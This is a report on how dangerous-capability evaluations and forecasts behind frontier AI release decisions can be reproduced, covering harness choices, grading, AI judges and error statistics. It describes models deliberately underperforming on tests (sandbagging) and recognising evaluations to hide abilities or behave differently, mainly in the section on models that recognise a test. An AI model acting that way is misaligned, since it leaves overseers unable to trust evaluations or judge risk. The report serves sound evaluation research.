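# Reproducibility of dangerous-capability evaluations and forecasts used for AI release decisions

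## What it means to check a capability result

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, run these tests before they release a model. Most tests concern biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, or the automation of AI research. Some consist of exam questions that a computer can mark quickly. Others need human volunteers, who attempt a stand-in for a harmful task with or without the model's help, so that testers can measure uplift, which is how much the model improves people's performance.

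The developer then publishes a model report (many companies call it a system card or model card), which describes the tests and their results. Outsiders who want to know how dangerous a new model might be usually start from this document, but it often gives them little information. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists thin public reporting of safety tests among the field's unsolved problems. So a reader who learns that a model is "below our threshold" has to ask how much of that claim she could verify herself.

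### From a test to a release decision

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards or a halt. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the twelve safety policies AI companies had published by December 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine. Most companies state their thresholds in words, though xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores.

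OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is typical. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools of 2021 did. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the higher "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems with no human involved, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on such a target given only a high-level goal. At that level, safeguards must be in place during development.

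OpenAI treats a test score as one input to a deliberation. Its staff run automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability level in question. They compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide that the model has reached the level, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study, such as an attack exercise by experts or a test by an outside organisation. OpenAI says the determination "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the model has reached the level, the group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

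A superseded version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a more explicit rule, which allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough from the existing thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the original policy also promised a pause if the company could not put adequate mitigations in place in time, and it describes the February 2026 version as a substantial update. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a long chapter on periodic Risk Reports and their external review.

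OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows the whole route from a capability result to a release decision. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's notice of 7 August, said that preliminary results were too strong for the company to rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September it had more evidence, and *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the threshold. Two days later OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections, as its first model at that level (*Safety overview*, 2026).

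The definition of the threshold may change. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. Yet in late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still used the April 2025 definition of "Critical".

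### The chain behind a score

Suppose a developer gives a new model 100 hacking tasks and the model solves 40. The developer had set its indicative threshold at 50, so it concludes that the model is below the threshold for dangerous cyber ability. There are seven steps between the model and that conclusion, and somebody made a choice at each one.

| Link | The choice in the example | What a reader needs in order to check it |
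|---|---|---|
| Model | Which checkpoint, or saved version, the developer tested | The identity of the tested version and of the released one |
| Elicitation | The prompts, tools, extra training and computing budget that the testers used to draw out the model's full ability | The settings, and the harness: the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and records its answers |
| Tasks | Which 100 tasks, and how hard they are | The tasks, or a fair sample |
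| Grading | What counted as "solved" | The grading rule and the records of the attempts |
| Statistical analysis | How many attempts became one figure, 40 | The result of every attempt, and the code |
| Threshold | Why 50 and not 35 | The argument that connects 50 to real harm |
| Conclusion | How "40 is less than 50" became "below the threshold" | The other evidence and the reasons for the decision |

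A reader who has only the score, 40 of 100, can check that it is below the developer's threshold of 50, provided that the developer has published the threshold. She can also estimate a rough margin for chance if she assumes that the tasks are independent. She can learn little else from the score. For example, she can't tell whether the model tried the other 60 tasks and failed or refused to attempt them, or whether the testers spent a day or three months on the prompts.

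Publishing a series of scores doesn't help much if the steps that produced them stay private. OpenAI has published its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and has proposed it as part of the basis for shared capability limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch account, reports that the values come from the company's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. In the same account, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that such values are hard to compare between laboratories.

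### Four ways to check a result

A reader who has more than the score can check a result in several ways, but scientists don't agree on what to call them. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) documents groups of researchers who use "reproducibility" and "replicability" in opposite senses. This report follows the US National Academies' definitions, as summarised in *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023), in which reproducibility involves the original data and code and replicability involves collecting new data. The Turing Way, a handbook project for open research, adds the term "robustness", and *The TELOS Collaboration Approach to Reproducibility and Open Science* (2025) adopts its wording.

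Reproduction means getting the same result from the original data and code. In the example, the developer hands over the records of all the model's attempts, together with the grading and analysis code. An outsider runs the code and checks whether the result is 40 again. This catches arithmetic errors, tasks missing from the count, and grading code that doesn't match the description in the model report. The outsider doesn't need access to the model, but because she is working from the testers' records, she can't learn whether they prompted it well.

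She does need the model for a replication, which means running the test again and reaching a consistent finding with newly collected results. If she tests the same model on the same 100 tasks, or on 100 new ones of the same kind, and it solves 43, whether that is consistent with the original 40 depends on how much such scores vary by chance.

Reproduction and replication can be confused. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) defines reproducible work as redoing an experiment with the same data and the same analytical tools. If "data" means the 100 tasks, a fresh run on them would count as reproduction. But a language model can answer the same question differently on each run, so a fresh run produces new results, and calling it a replication seems more useful.

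A conclusion is robust if it still holds under other reasonable choices of analysis. Suppose the developer ran every task five times, counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least three times, and found that the model solved 40 of 100 tasks. On eight of the tasks the target computer never started, and the developer counted those as failures. Leaving them out gives 40 of 92, or 43 per cent, which is still under the threshold. But a real attacker can keep trying, so it would also be reasonable to count a task as solved if the model succeeded even once in five attempts. If that raised the count to 58, the conclusion would be reversed with the same data. The conclusion would therefore not be robust, even though repeating the developer's original analysis would still give 40.

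Validity is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. A result can pass the other three checks and still lack it. Suppose the 100 tasks are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player looks for a planted flaw, but the threshold concerns attacks on well-defended real systems. Puzzle scores could then understate or overstate the danger a model poses to those systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by an association of AI developers, says that such puzzles capture only limited aspects of real cyber threats and that the validity of benchmarks often goes under-examined.

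A test result can also be invalid because the model's training data contained test material, a problem called contamination. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's staff suspected contamination and built a replacement test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. Rerunning ExploitBench would not have removed the doubt, because a model that had memorised the answers would give them again.

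Even a valid capability test measures only what a model can do. Risk also depends on who has access to the model and what obstacles they face. Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluation results alone cannot convey that risk.

### Showing that an ability exists, and showing that it doesn't

The developer's conclusion in the example rests on the 60 failures rather than the 40 successes, which matters because success and failure require different evidence.

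A single documented success is enough to show that an ability exists, regardless of how many other attempts failed or whether a better prompt would have worked sooner. While working through the V8 tasks, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate tests under expert supervision, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI committed to reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers, who can independently confirm that the flaws are real.

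A success must be genuine, so the checker has to rule out memorised answers, leaks in the test environment and human help. The success must also match the capability threshold. OpenAI's framework has two routes to Critical. One involves exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems, and the other involves a novel attack from start to finish. The examples in OpenAI's announcement come from a browser, a browser component and an operating system. They establish a serious ability, but concluding that the model can exploit "many" systems, or carry out a novel attack from start to finish, depends on OpenAI's wider investigation. Few readers will have much reason to complain, since OpenAI was arguing for the more cautious classification, but they still can't check the inference.

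A failed test shows that a model lacks an ability only if the elicitation was strong enough. The model may have refused on safety grounds, lacked a tool, run out of computing budget or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may give a model fewer attempts, less computing time or weaker tools than later users will have. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Only seven of the twelve company policies that METR compared addressed elicitation.

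In a serious attempt to measure a model's capability, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, testers use a version of the model trained to refuse less, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals. They work with the staff who trained the model, and try the prompts, tools and computing time that a realistic adversary could use. They separate failures that a better tool would fix from failures that look fundamental. They also add a safety margin to the result or give it an expiry date, since outsiders often find better techniques within months of a release.

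Developers can argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability without testing everything. They can show that it scores consistently below an older model that they already consider safe, which takes little effort but is only as reliable as the benchmarks. They can also pick a step that experts consider indispensable to an attack, such as skilled laboratory work, and show that the model can't get a novice past it. In principle, one such step is enough, but the experts may have picked the wrong one, and an attacker could combine two models that fail at different steps. The most direct method is to have participants simulate a large part of the attack with and without the model, but finding no difference is weak evidence if they didn't get as much help from the model as they could have.

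This asymmetry explains OpenAI's wording on 7 August. The company did not yet have the evidence to establish that Astra was at the Critical level, but it could no longer defend the claim that Astra was below it. It restricted the work anyway. Acting before the level was established seems right if, as the Frontier Model Forum argues, missing a harmful ability is worse than doing some unnecessary testing.

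### How a forecast differs

Some threshold decisions don't rest on a test of any existing model. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy that concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expects to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But they rest on different kinds of evidence, so an outsider would have to check them differently.

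A forecast depends on past data, equations for how the quantities change, parameters that somebody chose, and code that turns these into a date or a probability. Suppose that on the invented hacking test, the developer's last three models, six months apart, solved 10, 20 and 40 tasks. If the score doubles every six months, it reaches the threshold of 50 about two months after the third model. If it follows a straight line fitted to the same points by least squares, it takes nearly five months. An outsider with the data and the code can reproduce either answer exactly, but neither is robust to the choice of curve. Choosing between the curves requires an argument about why scores rise, which three data points can't provide.

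A forecast can't be replicated in the same way as a test. A second team can collect new data on past models and build its own forecast, and agreement between the two forecasts would give both some support. But there will be only one outcome to compare them with, and a single outcome can't show that a forecast probability of 30 per cent was wrong.

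## What must be held fixed to rerun an evaluation

A second team replicating a capability test has to match the model, the set-up, the tasks and the grading. If its score differs from the developer's, the first test may have contained an error, or the second team may have guessed a setting wrong. Some of the best public evidence on which settings matter comes from government institutes that test AI models. Ten of them form the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network has published three joint tests, the most recent from July 2025. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found no later one in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

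### The model

A model's name doesn't identify which checkpoint an evaluator tested, and the developer may release a different one. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, had four business days with GPT-6 Astra before its public release. If OpenAI changed Astra after that, a team repeating SecureBio's tests on the public version would be testing a different model, and a different score wouldn't mean that SecureBio made a mistake.

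A single checkpoint can run in different ways. Operators often quantise a model, which means storing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) at lower precision to save memory. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' report on the first joint test, lists quantisation, hosting and hardware among the choices that may change a score.

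Refusals are a bigger obstacle for outsiders, who rarely get the version trained to refuse less. OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections, so an outsider who tries the browser-hacking tasks from OpenAI's investigation on the public product may get only refusals. These would be evidence about the safeguards but not about the model's ability to do the tasks.

Outsiders can rerun a test on a closed model only while the developer keeps the model in service, because it runs on the developer's own computers. After that, they can still reproduce the score from the saved records, if the testers kept them and will share them. Outsiders can also lose access while the model is still in service. Adan and colleagues describe Uhura, a test in African languages by the research community Masakhane. Masakhane used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their commercial services, partly on free credits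 from OpenAI, and Adan and colleagues found no documented terms for renewing those credits.

If a model's weights are public, a team has no deadline for rerunning an evaluation of it. The network's first joint test used Llama-3.1 405B, which a team can still run today. But a team also has to know which model to download. The report on the third test identifies its six models only as A to F, so a reader can't repeat the tests on the same models, even though several of them have open weights.

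### Prompts, limits and other settings

In the first joint test, in October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes each ran Llama-3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. For GSM8K, all three put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked the model to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same eight. The model scored 96.4 per cent in the US institute's run, 94.8 in the UK's and 89.9 in Singapore's.

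The institutes then shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and to the code that extracted the final answer from its text. A model can solve a problem and still score nothing if the limit cuts it off too early or the code doesn't recognise the form of the answer. The institutes couldn't have found the cause from the scores alone. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

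On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The UK gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US gave no examples but asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time tuning detailed instructions to the test, and got 82.7. (These are F1 scores, which combine how many of the model's answers were right with how many of the right answers it found.) The spread of more than nine points came from legitimate choices of elicitation. Because the US prompt differed from the UK's in more than one way, readers can't tell from the scores which change raised the result.

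For the second joint test, in February 2025, the network agreed on its prompts for the cybersecurity tasks beforehand and ran them all with the same software, Inspect. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that this saved time in reviewing the results. But the exercise was less informative about replication, because the UK ran the cybersecurity tests for everyone and Singapore ran the tests of model safeguards in all ten languages. Australia and Japan did repeat the safeguard tests in one language each, to see whether the computing environment changed the results. Adan and colleagues found that in all three exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no documented run in any of them. Of the exercises the network has published, the first is still the closest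 to several institutes replicating one another's work.

The third exercise studied the evaluation settings. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, E and F, on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and Intercode, an easier set of 79. The testers started from a common baseline of ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, then changed one setting at a time.

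| Setting changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Prompt (two alternatives that asked for more structured reasoning) | On Intercode, Model E fell from 67.5 per cent to 62.0 and 62.8; Model F fell from 56.5 to 55.6 and 50.8 |
| Tools (no Python tool, or no command-line tool) | Success fell slightly; without the Python tool, token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F |
| Token limit (doubled to 5 million) | Almost no additional successes |
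| Temperature, which controls randomness (raised from 0.55 to 1.15) | Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39 per cent; Model F was much less sensitive |

In a statistical analysis of all the runs, only temperature had a significant effect, and only on Model E. I would not extend this result to frontier models.

The tool test was mild, because Python stayed on the machine and the models ran it from the command line. This used far more tokens, so the missing tool could have mattered more under a tighter limit. The models were also weak, solving only about a tenth of Cybench, and a stuck model gains little from a higher limit. Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit could hide a stronger model's abilities.

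Even a careful report can mislead a team trying to rerun its evaluation. The report's detailed analysis finds that Model E got worse as temperature rose, but its closing list of findings attributes the decline to Model F. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, also names Model F. A reader would need the results of the individual runs to tell which is right.

The rule for combining attempts matters too. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some of its ten attempts and failed them in others, and the same happened to Model E on 39 tasks. All of those count as solved if one success is enough, and many might not under a stricter rule. (How far such scores vary by chance is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

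### One model, two harnesses

Changing the harness changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 much more. ARC-AGI-3 tests general ability rather than dangerous capabilities, but both set-ups used on Astra are well documented. The model has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Its score depends on whether it finishes and how few actions it needs.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, gives headline scores of 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's internal reasoning between requests and condense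 long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work.

The headline pair doesn't isolate the harness, because the two runs also differed in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize published the full set:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
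| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |

The choice of harness makes a difference of 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Effort matters a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the other, so a team can't assume that the effect of one setting stays the same when another changes. More effort doesn't always help. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with effort set to none than with it set to low.

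Both scores are correct, but they suit different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models. If this had been a hacking test, though, the Provider Adapter score would have been more relevant to a release decision, because an attacker can use whatever memory features the company sells. With an indicative threshold of 80, the choice of harness alone would have determined whether Astra scored above or below it.

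When a score is reported without its set-up, readers can't tell which harness produced it. OpenAI announced Astra's 99.9 per cent as reaching the test's ceiling. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that coverage, including its own, compared that figure with 7.8 per cent for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7 per cent. That is still a large improvement, but much of the apparent gap came from the change of harness.

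ARC Prize's testing code is public, which helps a second team rerun the evaluation. But the Provider Adapter preserves reasoning that even ARC Prize can't see, so the same code could produce a different score if OpenAI changed how its service handles that reasoning. Repeating all twelve runs would also be expensive, at about $360,000, since each cost between about $17,000 and $50,000.

### The tasks

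ARC Prize keeps the games behind these scores private. Private tasks protect a test from contamination. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that NIST, the US standards agency, has built around this idea. It tests models on data they can't have seen in advance, starting with models that process images as well as text. Some developers also withhold tasks for security reasons. But a second team without the tasks has to write similar ones, and then it can't easily tell whether a different score comes from the model or the new tasks.

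Public tasks change as well, often without a change of name. For the third joint test, the institutes adapted tasks about fraud and leaks of private information from public benchmarks. They turned requests for instructions into requests for action, merged similar tools and rewrote others. Some of the original benchmarks used a language model to simulate the tools, so the same action could produce different results on different runs. The institutes replaced these simulated tools with fixed code. This made the test easier to repeat, but after all these changes its results are not comparable with scores on the original benchmarks.

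Other tasks are broken. The instructions for Intercode's task 79 named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues found that this mistake directly caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Both models failed task 7 on every attempt, probably because the test machine couldn't fetch an online file that opened in an ordinary browser. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. Those figures are rough, and a stronger model might have found a way around many of the faults. In a dangerous-capability test, broken tasks make a model look safer than it is. They also affect reruns, because a second team that corrects the file name in task 79, or drops the task, will get a different score from the same model.

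### The grading

Graders need an answer key, but people can disagree about the correct answers for realistic tasks. In the fraud and privacy tasks, the institutes disagreed over whether an agent acts wrongly if it sends personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. That judgement determines whether completing the task counts as a pass or a fail. These tasks tested how safely a model behaves rather than its dangerous capabilities, but capability tests with open-ended answers have the same problem.

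Testers increasingly use another AI model to grade the results. In the third exercise, two AI judges assessed the same records as human reviewers. One disagreed with the humans on about 23 per cent of tasks on average and the other on about 28 per cent, and in most languages the judges were more lenient. When an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts, for example, both judges classified the request as harmless. The institutes had to rewrite the judges' instructions during the exercise because the first version described only ways to fail.

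Human marks are an imperfect standard, since reviewers sometimes disagreed about the same record. Still, disagreement on this scale means that a team could change a score just by changing the judge. If the judge is a commercial model, its developer may change it with an update. A team can guard against this by saving the original transcripts and having the new judge mark them again before it marks new ones. The choice of judge may also give some models an advantage. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had warned of AI judges that favour longer answers, or models from their own developer.

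### Models that recognise a test

A second team can match every condition described so far and still repeat a misleading result, because the model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently from how it would in real use. It might refuse a harmful request that it would otherwise carry out, hide an ability, or comply with a request because it believes the harm is imaginary.

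In one test by Seah and colleagues, an agent told to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number did so, and its output described the task as an exercise in simulating a real application. The English tests produced at least two such cases for one model and at least five for the other, out of 156 tasks each. These shares are small, but they include only cases in which the model's output expressed suspicion that the task was simulated. Some of the clues to the simulation came from crude tools, such as a simulated code-search site that didn't accept the usual search commands.

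These were models from 2025 or earlier, and the problem seems to be growing. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching, according to NPR. In the same report, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, sees fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. But a model can act differently in a test without having such goals.

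An exact rerun can't show whether a score depends on the model recognising that it is being tested, because it reproduces any clues in the original test environment. A better check is to repeat the evaluation with more realistic tools and files while keeping the tasks equally difficult. If the score changes, the original result may have depended on the model recognising the test.

### What a second team would need

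The network's members agree that evaluations should be repeatable in principle, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, but they haven't settled how much testers should share when the methods themselves could help someone cause harm. Detailed guidance is recent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) asks testers to record each change they make to a test, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It leaves tests of agents, the kind that caused most of the trouble above, to other guides. Taken together, the cases suggest that a second team would need:

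- the exact checkpoint and its numerical precision, with a note of any refusal training or safety filters, and access to that version for long enough to run the test;
- every prompt, including worked examples, and a record of the prompts that the testers tried and dropped;
- the temperature and other sampling settings, the reasoning effort, and the limits on tokens, time and messages;
- the number of attempts per task and the rule for combining them;
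- the harness code, and a description of any memory features that run on the developer's side;
- a copy of the test machine, with its tools, files and level of internet access;
- the tasks as the model saw them, with a list of corrections and exclusions, or a way to run the test on private tasks without seeing them;
- the answer key, the code that extracts answers, and the version and instructions of any AI judge, along with a sample of human marks to check it against;
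- the full transcript of every attempt, including the ones left out of the score, with a note of any in which the model appeared to recognise the test.

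## How much a result varies by chance

A second team could match everything on that list and still get a different score. A language model normally chooses each token at random from several likely ones, so two runs with identical settings can produce different answers. At a temperature of zero the model always takes the most likely token, but its answers can still vary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science attributes some of this variation to batching, in which a provider's computers process many customers' requests together. The mix of requests in a batch can affect how the hardware rounds its sums, and a tiny rounding difference sometimes changes which token the model picks. In a long hacking task, one different command at the start can determine whether the attack succeeds hours later.

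Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises testers not to lower the temperature just to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour they are measuring. In one of his examples, a model averages 67 per cent on true-or-false questions at normal temperature and 75 per cent at zero. He recommends instead running each question several times and averaging the results.

### The margin around a score

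The choice of tasks adds to the variation. The 100 hacking tasks in the invented example are a sample of all the tasks that the developer could have written, and another 100 might have been a little easier or harder. The standard error measures how far a score typically lies from the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. If the model attempts each task once and the tasks are independent, the standard error is

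√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. For 40 out of 100, this gives 4.9 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from 30.4 to 49.6. (If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 per cent of such intervals would contain the true value.) The developer's threshold of 50 lies just outside.

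A replication that scored 43 on 100 new tasks would be consistent with the original 40. The standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so chance alone often produces a gap of 3.

Scores should vary less when a team reruns the same 100 tasks, because only the model's randomness is left. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the wider set. A release decision usually depends on the wider set, because attackers won't restrict themselves to the developer's tasks. But the interval for the wider set is valid only if the tasks are a fair sample of it. If the tasks are easier than real attacks, extra runs won't correct the score.

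Repeating each task reduces the chance variation in a result, but only up to a point. Miller considers a case where the model's probability of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks. Making two attempts per task instead of one cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and making four cuts it by half. More attempts can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks.

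### Tasks that aren't independent

Suppose the 100 hacking tasks run on 20 target machines, five to a machine, and a model that breaks into a machine solves all five tasks on it. The developer then has 20 independent observations rather than 100. The standard error rises to 11 points and the interval runs from about 19 to 61, so the developer can no longer conclude from a score of 40 that the model's true score is below 50.

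That is an extreme case, but the effect can be large in real tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller allowed for questions that share a passage, the standard error tripled.

Repeated attempts at one task are related in the same way. In the third joint exercise, Model F attempted each of Intercode's 79 tasks ten times and succeeded in 56.5 per cent of its attempts. Treating all 790 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 1.8 points. But if Model F nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others, the true standard error could be as high as 5.6 points, the value for 79 independent observations. Testers can avoid understating the error by averaging the attempts on each task first and calculating the standard error from the 79 averages.

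A developer who argues that a new model is weaker than an older, safe one can reduce the uncertainty by giving both models the same tasks and comparing their scores task by task, so that differences in difficulty largely cancel out. In Miller's example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. The paper reports the reduction as a third, but its figures give a half. An outsider who has only the two overall scores can't make this comparison.

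### One simulated attack, ten runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. No earlier model had completed it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 runs.

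The standard-error formula works badly with so few runs. For 0 out of 10, it gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval is more reliable. It contains every success rate for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that rate. Its two ends are

(x + z²/2n ± z√(x(1 − x)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where x is the observed share, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. For 3 of 10 the interval runs from 11 to 60 per cent, and for 6 of 10 from 31 to 83 per cent.

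If the checkpoints were equally capable and the nine successes fell among the 20 runs by chance, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur about 37 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). Researchers usually want p below 0.05 before they claim a difference, and the newer checkpoint would have needed nine successes to reach that threshold. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from 30 to 60 per cent, AISI would have needed between 40 and 50 runs of each checkpoint, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens per run.

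These counts alone don't establish whether the newer checkpoint is better or the two are equal. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems that the earlier one had failed to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. AISI concluded that later versions of one model can meaningfully change estimates of what frontier systems can do. That seems plausible because the newer checkpoint did better on both tasks, but the results on The Last Ones wouldn't support it alone. Since each set of ten runs used a single network, the intervals describe the model's success on that network and give little indication of how it would do on another.

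Step counts give more information than completion counts from the same runs, because a completion count scores a run that fails at step 31 the same as one that fails at step 2. The earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Three of the ten Mythos runs reached all 32 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. That spread implies a standard error of at least two steps for the Mythos average. If Opus 4.6's runs varied about as much, the six-step gap could be up to about twice the standard error of the gap, which is borderline evidence of a difference. The completion counts, three of ten runs for Mythos and none of ten for Opus 4.6, give much weaker evidence (p = 0.21).

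Each step depends on earlier ones, so ten runs of 32 steps provide ten independent observations, not 320. AISI's charts show the range from the worst run to the best, which tends to widen as testers add runs and is not a confidence interval. To calculate a confidence interval, readers would need the number of steps completed in each run. Testers should also choose their measure before they see the results, because the same attack can be scored in more than one way. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, scores it on nine milestones.

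### What ten failures can rule out

Suppose a model fails all ten runs of a test. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 26 per cent. So at one-sided 95 per cent confidence, ten failures are compatible with any success rate up to about 26 per cent. At that rate, an attacker using the model would need about four attempts on average to succeed. A tester would need 59 failures in a row to lower the limit to 5 per cent, and 299 to lower it to 1 per cent.

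AISI reported in its first post that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, but didn't give the number of runs. It cautioned that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure didn't necessarily show that the model was weak at attacking industrial systems. AISI also expected performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. More runs with the same set-up would not have solved either problem.

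A perfect score also leaves the true success rate uncertain. AISI has only six narrow hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. At the same confidence level, six out of six is compatible with a success rate as low as 61 per cent on tasks of that kind. AISI calculates error bars for its time-horizon estimates by randomly resampling tasks and runs 1,000 times. METR also uses this technique, which is called bootstrapping.

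### Trials with human volunteers

Human trials are the hardest evaluations to repeat. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone, using harmless substitutes, on five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

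The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The table gives risk ratios, which are the success rate with models divided by the rate without.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
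|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
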